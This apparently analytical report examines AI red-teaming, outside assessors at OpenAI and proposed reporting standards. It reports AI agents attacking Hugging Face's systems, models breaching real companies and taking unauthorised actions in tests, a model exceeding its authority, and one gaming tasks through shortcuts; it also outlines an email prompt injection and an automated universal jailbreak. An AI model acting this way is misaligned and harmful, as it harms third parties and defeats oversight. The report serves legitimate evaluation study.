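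Ahmad and colleagues list six limitations of red-teaming. Findings go out of date as a model changes, and the work costs more than many organisations can afford. It can distress the testers and give attackers ideas. Testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in research or business. As models give more expert answers, fewer people will be able to judge whether those answers are dangerous.

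This list includes the testers' outside interests but omits OpenAI's own interest in a reassuring result. Ahmad and colleagues write that independent experts strengthen trust by reducing conflicts of interest, but OpenAI chooses the experts and what they can see. They come closer to addressing this problem in their conclusion, where they call for "externally specified thresholds" and some form of accountability for the risks that testers discover, though they propose no such threshold.

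They also give no figures for the number of testers, their hours or pay, the number of findings, or the share that OpenAI fixed. Much of the description covers what instructions or reports "might" contain rather than what OpenAI did with a particular model. They refer readers to OpenAI's system cards for those details.

### Microsoft's account of more than 100 products

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. Microsoft formed the team in 2018, and its members say they wrote the paper partly to address doubts about whether AI red-teaming works.

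They describe every attack under the same headings, which they call a threat model ontology: the system they are testing, the actor they are imitating, the methods that actor uses, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact. In their example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. The actor is a scammer, who sends an email with hidden instructions for the assistant. The weakness is that language models struggle to distinguish their user's instructions from text they are only supposed to read. The impact could be that the user clicks on a malicious link and loses private data.

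Microsoft's team imitates attackers and also ordinary people who run into a failure by accident, such as a grieving user who asks a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it, and complain that most research ignores such cases.

The first of their eight lessons is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. A model is more worrying when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with a short story, and attacking a small model with coded messages it cannot read is pointless. The second lesson is that simple tricks often work as well as mathematical attacks, which usually need access to the model's inner workings.

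Bullwinkel and colleagues also insist that red-teaming differs from running a fixed set of safety questions, because only red-teaming can find kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet. Automation helps a team try more attacks and estimate how often a failure happens, and Microsoft has released its own tool for this, PyRIT. But people remain essential. The team found that a language model can recognise hate speech well enough, but only specialists can reliably judge answers about medicine or weapons.

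The sixth lesson is that harms such as bias and offensive content are common but hard to measure. The team may not know how often a prompt will produce a bad reply, why it does so, or whether everyone would call the reply harmful. The seventh is that language models bring new security problems and make old ones worse. The last is that the work will never be complete.

In one case study of an old problem, the red team found that an application using generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to reach parts of the system that should have been closed to users. The developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

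This is the only one of the paper's five case studies that reports a repair, and the flaw was in ordinary software, which is usually easier to repair than a model. In another case, the team tested an image generator for gender bias by sending it each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four pictures of a secretary and a boss, but they don't report the counts from the labelling or say what anyone did in response.

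The paper explains that the red team only identifies risks, while the product teams develop the repairs. That division is reasonable, but it means that the paper usually stops before the repairs, the part a sceptic would most like to read about. It does not report how many operations found a serious problem, how many problems the product teams fixed, or whether any product came out late as a result.

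Bullwinkel and colleagues do offer a useful reply to Spelda and Stritecky on guarantees. They agree that nobody can guarantee a safe system, but they borrow a more modest aim from computer security, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. Red-teaming could serve that aim without proving a model safe. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that getting around most models' safeguards was still cheap, so by their own standard the industry had made little progress by early 2025. A developer could report progress by publishing how many hours a skilled tester needed to break the safeguards before and after a repair, but neither company's paper does so.

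### Do exercises find anything useful?

Red-teaming has uncovered specific problems, so the general complaint that it finds nothing useful is wrong. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found the model would sometimes imitate the user's own voice without being asked. DALL-E's testers found that they could get past the filter on sexual images with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms.

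In a further example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and discovered otherwise only after more work. A fixed set of test questions would probably have missed this.

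The companies chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often red-teaming succeeds. But they are enough to refute the claim that it never does, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing flaws in its own products.

Many exercises may still find very little, particularly those that limit testers to a fixed list. Microsoft could say more than most about how often exercises find something serious, since it presumably knows which of its 80 operations did.

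### Do the findings change anything?

Red-teaming findings do sometimes lead to changes. After testers got around DALL-E's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them before release. It also used the GPT-4o recordings to build protections against the model departing from its preset voice. Microsoft's developers replaced the faulty video component.

The evidence for the charge comes mostly from outside the large developers' own exercises. The outsourced tester in China whose boss hinted that the defenders should win did not work for OpenAI or Microsoft, and the academics whose attacks got a muted response were uninvited outsiders. These cases show that organisations can ignore red-teamers, but not how often the large developers do so. A developer could answer the charge with a short record of how many serious problems its testers found, how many it fixed, and how many of the fixes held when new testers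 tried again.

None of the exercises in the 2024 review had stopped a release, which would be the plainest sign that findings matter. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

It is unclear whether those tests included red-teaming. A model can exceed its authority unprovoked during an ordinary task, and a developer would notice this in routine testing. The decision is good evidence that poor test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but it counts against the complaint about red-teaming only if red-teamers found the problem or helped confirm it.

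The complaint that nobody acts on red-teaming findings fits some workplaces but is too strong as a general claim. A few repairs by the largest developers are documented, but there are no figures for the rest of the findings, so an outsider cannot tell whether these developers fix nearly everything or only the easy problems.

### Can outsiders tell?

The accounts from OpenAI and Microsoft give outsiders a better idea of what a competent red team does. They are much less help in judging a particular exercise, because a careless team could follow the same steps and report under the same headings. The complaint that outsiders cannot tell good red-teaming from bad was largely justified, based on what developers had published by early 2025.

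In 2026, OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside the company and examine some of its own evidence. Its earlier arrangement, which began with GPT-4, gave outside groups early versions of a model to test with their own methods, according to OpenAI. In September, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The same month, the company signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent assessment of its safety controls.

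OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Their work is broader than red-teaming, but it bears on the charge of security theater because they can check some of the safety claims that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. Much of the detail comes from the assessors' announcements and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes from several of them.

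| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
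| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

Apollo's assessment is the most closely connected to red-teaming. One of the four claims Apollo will check is that strong tests and red-teaming do not get the models to subvert their developers' intentions, so outsiders will in effect be auditing a red-teaming result.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest statement of terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the reasoning those models write before they answer. It can also read selected tests, many records of earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also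 approve the staff Transluce sends. It covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI will see it first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions affected its conclusions. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report.

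Apollo has similar terms on redaction, and says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. The rules for interviews are stricter. Apollo's staff can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

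#### The objection that OpenAI controls too much

Several researchers objected that these terms fall well short of what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed really able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak may hold a grievance, but he has direct knowledge because he was the technical contact for outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack.

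Mother Jones argued that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. It also reported that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomed the programme and thought the assessors were well chosen, but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

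OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, the first author of OpenAI's 2024 paper, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is not "employee-like", but regards the pilot as a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

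The critics are clearly right about Altman's promise. It is harder to say whether the terms are too restrictive for useful work. OpenAI has good reasons to screen visitors and protect trade secrets, and formal confirmation can keep a misunderstood remark from being published as a finding. But the best evidence of pressure on red-teamers in China came from people who spoke to researchers without their employers' approval. A manager who hints that the red team should lose is unlikely to confirm it formally, and an employee who wants to report the hint may not want the company to know about the conversation beforehand.

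The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. It would presumably cover any model that OpenAI tests and decides not to release, perhaps including GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders might learn how a test result stopped a release but be unable to tell the public. The safety committee would know, which has some value, but it is part of the organisation being examined.

The November terms are better than those of a pilot earlier in the year. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers were accompanied on site and that the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive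 information, and the two groups could not independently disclose that it had done so. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers when a removal matters.

#### How independent the assessors are

Assessors can also depend on a developer in less formal ways. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR uses AI companies' products for free and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff. It takes no other payment from the companies and has a conflict-of-interest policy. Some of these ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, where the people who understand the models have often worked with the people who build them.

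Goodfire is in a different position because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

Companies also control the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days before the model's release. According to NPR, SecureBio got four, although such work often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard it follows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms and that only a law would change this. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but does not require it.

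Anthropic has offered its embedded evaluators, from the consulting firm Accenture, the employee-like access that OpenAI's assessors lack. But Accenture has a business deal to promote Anthropic's products to other companies. An assessor with narrow access and no commercial tie may be more believable than one with full access who would lose a valuable partner by writing a harsh report.

The best-supported complaint is still that outsiders cannot tell whether the exercises make people safer, although this is becoming less true at OpenAI. The hidden work may be making people safer, so it is not quite theater in Schneier's sense. But until outsiders can check the work, public confidence depends on the announcement instead. Transluce has promised to publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and readers may learn as much about the arrangement from that list as from Transluce's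 findings.

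## Proposed rules for reporting, and how current reports measure up

Outside assessors will have internal access to only a few companies. Everyone else has to judge an exercise by the developer's report, and developers have no agreed rules for these reports. Since 2024, researchers, companies and standards bodies have proposed several sets of rules. These agree fairly well on how to describe a model and a test, but most cover little about the testers and even less about fixes.

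### The question bank of 2024

In the Carnegie Mellon review, Feffer and colleagues offer a question bank for planning and documenting an exercise, divided into questions for before, during and after it.

Under the proposed rules, the organisers specify the model's version, existing safeguards and stage of development before the exercise. They give a threat model and say whether they want to illustrate a few weaknesses, find a wide range of them, or measure one, such as the risk that a chatbot gives out a recipe for explosives. If they target one weakness, they explain why they chose it and how much of that risk they would accept. They also define success and describe the team, including how many testers come from outside, and what the testers know, gain by taking part and might overlook.

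The questions about the exercise cover the testers' time, computing power, instructions, access, methods and automated tools. One is whether the testers' resources realistically match the attacker's. Organisers who have to answer it will probably notice a mismatch, such as using conference visitors with fifty minutes each to represent a criminal gang with a year.

Under the proposed rules, organisers would say after the exercise who may read the findings and when, and would justify anything they withhold or delay. They would report the time, money, computing and expertise the exercise used, and compare the results with the definition of success they set beforehand. They would also say who is responsible for the fixes and how they will check that each one works.

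Feffer and colleagues say every report should at least cover the resources used, success against the stated goals, the fixes made, and other evaluations of the same model. Readers can use the other evaluations to see whether another test covered what the red team missed. None of the six exercises in the review was reported with its full cost, so all six would have fallen at least partly short on resources.

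Defining success beforehand keeps a developer from choosing an easier definition later, but only if an outsider can check when the developer wrote it down. The question bank includes no such check. It also sets no standard for the answers, so a company could complete it truthfully and describe a brief exercise run by inexperienced staff. That is acceptable in a reporting tool, since readers would know how limited the exercise was. A more serious gap is that Feffer and colleagues left evaluating the bank, and improving it with the people who would use it, to future research. Their review therefore gives no evidence that exercises planned with the bank turn out better.

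### STREAM, a checklist that outsiders can mark

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter rules in a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

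McCaslin and colleagues warn that the checklist is not sufficient for red-teaming, although they expect many of its requirements to matter there too. They don't assess each criterion's relevance to red-teaming, so the last column below is this report's judgement, based on what the exercises in earlier sections left unclear.

| Category | What the report should give | Does it carry over to red-teaming? |
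|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, the scores that would show a danger to be present or absent, and a sample question with an answer | Mostly, but a working attack is riskier to print than a test question |
| Test construction and grading | The number and format of the questions, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed | The grading does, but a free search has no fixed list of questions |
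| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out the model's best performance | Yes, with the testers' instructions added |
| Model performance | Typical and best scores, the margin of error, and results under other conditions | Mainly for automated attacks |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison | Only after a change, to what an attacker could do without the model |
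| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, forecasts, the time allowed before release, and disagreements | Yes |

The main thing STREAM lacks for red-teaming is rules for describing the attackers, because benchmarks have none. It does cover the people who grade answers and those who provide comparison scores. A red-teaming version would need to cover how many attackers took part, their fields, the hours they worked and the instructions they received. It should also cover whether they shared discoveries, which would make their attempts less independent.

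Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth a whole point. A report earns the half point for interpreting scores if it states whether a result is strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability. It earns the whole point if it gives the exact score ranges and states whether the developer chose them before the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would only lead to more testing.

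A red team could do the same. The developer might state in advance that it will consider its safeguards to have failed if three experts, working separately for forty hours each, find any method that works on most of a list of forbidden requests. Readers could then debate whether forty hours was enough, which is much more useful than debating whether the testing was "extensive".

STREAM counts information only if it is in the model report itself, even when the developer has published it elsewhere. This spares readers from assembling the evidence from several documents, though it seems harsh. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a report could get full marks while describing a poor test or a dangerous model, as long as it gave readers enough information to find that out.

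### A third party's word for the sensitive parts

STREAM lets a developer leave details that would help somebody build a weapon out of its public report. The report loses no marks for the omission if the developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

Developers can also black out part of a text. McCaslin and colleagues show a sample question about modifying a dangerous microbe, with the microbe's name and nearly all of the answer removed. Readers can still tell it from a quiz question, because the remaining text shows that it demanded a detailed laboratory protocol and a note places it at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

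The procedure suits red-teaming, where the sensitive part is often a prompt that still works, but its value depends on what the statement says. An institute that writes "we have received the list of attacks" confirms only that a list exists. Readers would learn something about safety if it reported that it had repeated twenty of the attacks after the repair and that three still worked. STREAM requires only that the statement be relevant to the withheld information, so either statement might meet the requirement.

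The third party must also be free to write the statement. The US government's testing center reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments in June 2026, and OpenAI's assessors work under the restrictions described in the last section. Under those terms, Apollo Research's reports will at least list the questions it could not assess, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi. A statement on withheld red-teaming results should include such a list too.

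### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) marked OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. For most tests, two of them marked separately before the group settled disagreements, and the companies could comment on the marks. The developers had published their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it.

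Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. For each criterion, Reed and colleagues took the best example they could find in any of the three reports. Judged this way, developers fully met 8 of the 23, partly met another 8, and missed 7. Individual tests did worse, and the first row of the table gives the count for one relatively well-reported test in each report.

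| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 | 11 of 23 | 5 of 19 |
| Margin of error on a virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human scores on the same virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance | No | No | No |
| Concrete conditions that would have disproved the conclusion | No | No | No |

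The virology rows are the most encouraging. Each company left out something that at least one competitor included, so both omissions must have been avoidable.

Reed and colleagues also show how an omission can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published the harder version only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have used it, but OpenAI could still have warned that the easier version might hide a difference between the models.

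Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The humans had taken a harder format of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model. A reader of the original report would have seen steady improvement but would not have learned that the model was at expert level.

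Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but printed none of them, even in part. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had recalled facts or worked out a plan.

Reed and colleagues picked three of the most detailed reports of the period, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. They excluded red-teaming, so their scores don't cover how well it was reported. The red-teaming passages would probably score lower, because a benchmark at least has a known number of questions and a marking scheme.

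### OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) covers attacks on safeguards. OpenAI wants every evaluation report to state which kind of claim it supports: what a model can do at its best, whether its safeguards hold, or how it compares with another model. The report should also describe the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the methods used to elicit the result, and the checks on whether the result is valid.

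Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, memory and chances to try again. The budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, also matters. When the UK's AISI raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. A report that left out the budget would have presented an arbitrary stopping point as the model's limit.

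Checks on validity can change a result just as much. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts. Not counting these as successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

OpenAI's advice on safeguards is that the test should match the adversary. Testers with too small a budget may miss an attack that a determined expert would find, and testers with too large a one may exaggerate the danger. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success where testers can repeat the attempt. If an attack works once in 50 tries and each try costs $2, a success costs about $100:

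$2 / 0.02 = $100

A cost of $100 per successful attack would not deter many criminals, even if only 2% of attempts succeed. Knowing this cost, a reader could apply the Microsoft red team's test of whether an attack costs more than it is worth.

OpenAI illustrates the point with AISI's red-teaming of GPT-5.5. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content for all kinds of malicious requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that applied the method automatically over long conversations. The table compares this short account with the question bank and OpenAI's advice.

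| Item | In the question bank? | In OpenAI's advice? | In OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.5 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes | Yes | Test safeguards against malicious hacking requests |
| Threat model | Yes | Yes, for tests of safeguards | An expert attacker, by implication |
| Testers' number and expertise | Yes | No | Experts at AISI, with no number |
| Hours | Yes | Yes, within the budget | Not given |
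| Access | Yes | Yes | Model named, safeguard settings not given |
| Instructions | Yes | In part | OpenAI supplied the requests, but does not print them |
| Findings | Yes | Yes | A universal jailbreak |
| Fixes | Yes | No | Not given |

OpenAI wrote only a few sentences, to make a point about harnesses, and AISI has published its own evaluation, so the missing details are not evidence that anyone hid anything. But they show how little a buyer can learn from a short summary, which would read the same whether a jailbreak took an hour or three months to find.

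The gaps in the advice are more important. OpenAI does not ask evaluators to describe themselves or to report what the developer repaired. The second omission is understandable, since evaluators may finish before the repairs begin, but the developer's own report then has to cover the repairs, and OpenAI doesn't say so. The list is also "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", an exception that could exclude most of its items.

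OpenAI asks those who measure its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run with Codex. This makes sense because customers are likely to use the models that way, but it also means OpenAI is setting terms for its own evaluators, who should be able to refuse and say why.

### Recording what actually ran

The description of a test can be wrong even when everyone is honest, as two developers learned in July 2026. Irregular, which tests models for both companies, had set up hacking exercises in a simulated environment. According to OpenAI, the models were told to find hidden information there and to expect no internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the public internet.

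In a similar incident with worse results, Anthropic's models got into the real computer systems of three organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a configuration error in a third party's test environment. Anthropic had deliberately left off the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions for these tests, but the models still had their safety training.

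Anthropic could work this out because it had kept the transcripts; scores alone would not have been enough. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic went back through 141,006 earlier runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The company began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July.

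A system card written before the review would presumably have described these tests as isolated, and its authors would have believed it. A useful record therefore includes both the planned settings and those someone checked during the test. For a red-teaming exercise, these settings include the model version, the active safeguards, the tools and networks the model could reach, and what the testers told it about its surroundings.

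That last item can change what a result means, because a model that attacks a real company while believing it is in a game has shown something different from one that knows the company is real. Paganini reports that Anthropic's three models behaved differently once they had evidence that the targets were real. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave one of those models, Claude Mythos 5, internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions there. Describing both cases as "hacking test, safeguards off" would be accurate but would omit the main difference between them.

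Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems working together, adds sources of variation to the result. Records help to separate these sources, but only if someone reads them. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Reports should state how much of the record people read.

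### Standards and audits still in preparation

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a document specifically about red-teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (ISO/IEC 42119-7). It will give guidance for every type of AI system, and its scope includes definitions, the choice of risks and attack methods, planning, and procedures for documenting and reporting findings. The project entered the work programme on 15 April 2025 as a newly registered project (stage 20.00). In August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

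A companion document, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* (42119-8), covers systems that take text and produce text. It was at the same stage in June 2026, though a working group had prepared a draft. Singapore proposed the document, and delegates discussed it in Singapore in April at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

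BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, the proposal for the second document, says that methods are fragmented and inconsistent and that developers themselves are asking for a standard. It limits red-teaming to attacks by prompt, which leaves out methods such as poisoning the training data. It also rules out specifying numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts.

A fixed minimum number of prompts would be a mistake, because the number needed depends on how rare the failure is. But the standard could require testers to publish how many prompts they used and how rare a failure they could have detected with that many. Without this, two companies could both follow the standard and show readers the same certificate, even if one had tested a hundred times as much as the other.

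The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers, has described how its members use outside assessors. These assessors may check the developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. Red-teaming is mostly the second of these. The Forum recommends giving the attackers realistic safeguards to test against, clear policies on forbidden content, and a list of known weaknesses so that they don't waste time. Such a list would have helped entrants in OpenAI's 2025 contest.

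The Forum admits that no prescribed standards exist and wants the industry to standardise how assessors conduct, document and report their work. But it does not list what the public should receive, and it qualifies much of what it recommends with "where appropriate". Its principle that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary is hard to reconcile with open-ended red-teaming, where nobody knows beforehand which information will be necessary.

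*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that better public reports aren't enough, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes that auditors with access to private information check companies' claims, as accountants do. Each audit report would give its scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, plus one of four levels of assurance. At the first level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at the third or fourth level.

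Stating a level of assurance would improve red-teaming, because readers would know whether the auditor had watched the exercise and read the records or had only read the developer's summary. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after the developer changes the model. The public might get a redacted version of the findings, while the board and sometimes a regulator would see everything.

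Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from the proposal. But they also propose a body to supervise the auditors and rules to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announces another such effort. The company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. Its specifications are still to come, and those for red-teaming will presumably depend on documents that ISO has not finished.

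### Misuse, cost and box-ticking

Developers can object that detailed reporting might help attackers. The arguments in the section on Anthropic's two exercises apply here too, and developers can mostly avoid the problem by reporting the facts about the exercise while withholding the details of the attack. Redacted examples and third-party statements address much of the remaining concern, but not all of it, since even a list of the areas where a model did well could direct an attacker's attention.

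Cost is a reasonable worry, particularly for small developers and for safety teams that write model reports in a hurry before a launch. McCaslin and colleagues wrote out their own sample answers and found that a few sentences were often enough. They also supply a three-page template. For red-teaming, most of the facts cost almost nothing to report, because the organiser already knows how many people it hired and for how long. The bookshop's supplier from the first section could cover the essentials like this:

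> Two booksellers spent six hours each trying to make the chatbot name the murderer in twenty detective novels. They used the public website, with the filter on. We told them to try anything a customer might type. They made 200 attempts, and 30 produced a clear spoiler, not counting hints. We then changed the filter to catch names spelled backwards. Two new testers made another 200 attempts under the same instructions, and 9 succeeded. We did not test for insults or for recommendations unsuitable for children.

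The shop and the second-round numbers are invented, but the paragraph covers every row of the GPT-5.5 table in fewer than a hundred words. The expensive parts of good practice are the second round of testing and the comparison with people who don't have the model. Both are expenses of testing whether the product is safe, and it costs nothing for a developer that skips them to say so in one sentence.

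The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. Once companies know outsiders will count the criteria they meet, some will write whatever earns the point. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking concrete questions, so that vague text earns no credit. For example, they ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anybody independently reviewed the answers, rather than whether the report describes how the developer built the test.

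Concrete questions don't prevent false answers, though. McCaslin and colleagues themselves cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Volkswagen would have scored well on a checklist for emissions reports. Only somebody with access to the cars could catch the manipulation, which is the best argument for the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. They also warn that auditing itself could become a "checkbox exercise".

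A single score makes the problem worse. STREAM gives as much credit for describing the format of the questions as for explaining what would have disproved the conclusion, so a buyer would do better to ignore the total and look at which criteria a developer missed.

### Which of these rules bind anyone

None of the lists above is binding. Developers can ignore the question bank and STREAM, OpenAI's playbook is advice, and the two ISO documents, once finished, will be voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

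The European Union and California do have binding rules, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises. The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show that they meet these obligations by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which describes how they identify and handle the most serious risks, and a report on each model, which covers how they assessed and reduced those risks. These documents go to the regulator, so a hospital choosing a chatbot may never see the details.

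California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is unclear. By their description, neither set of rules requires a developer to publish how many red-teamers it used, how many hours they worked or what instructions they received.

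One drawback of the California approach is that companies that promise less have fewer commitments to violate. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than it promises. But a framework that combined the best commitment on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies could make firmer promises.

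Most of the twelve scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Stelling and colleagues include open-ended red-teaming under this item. If a developer has not committed to open-ended red-teaming, it cannot be fined for breaking a commitment to do it.
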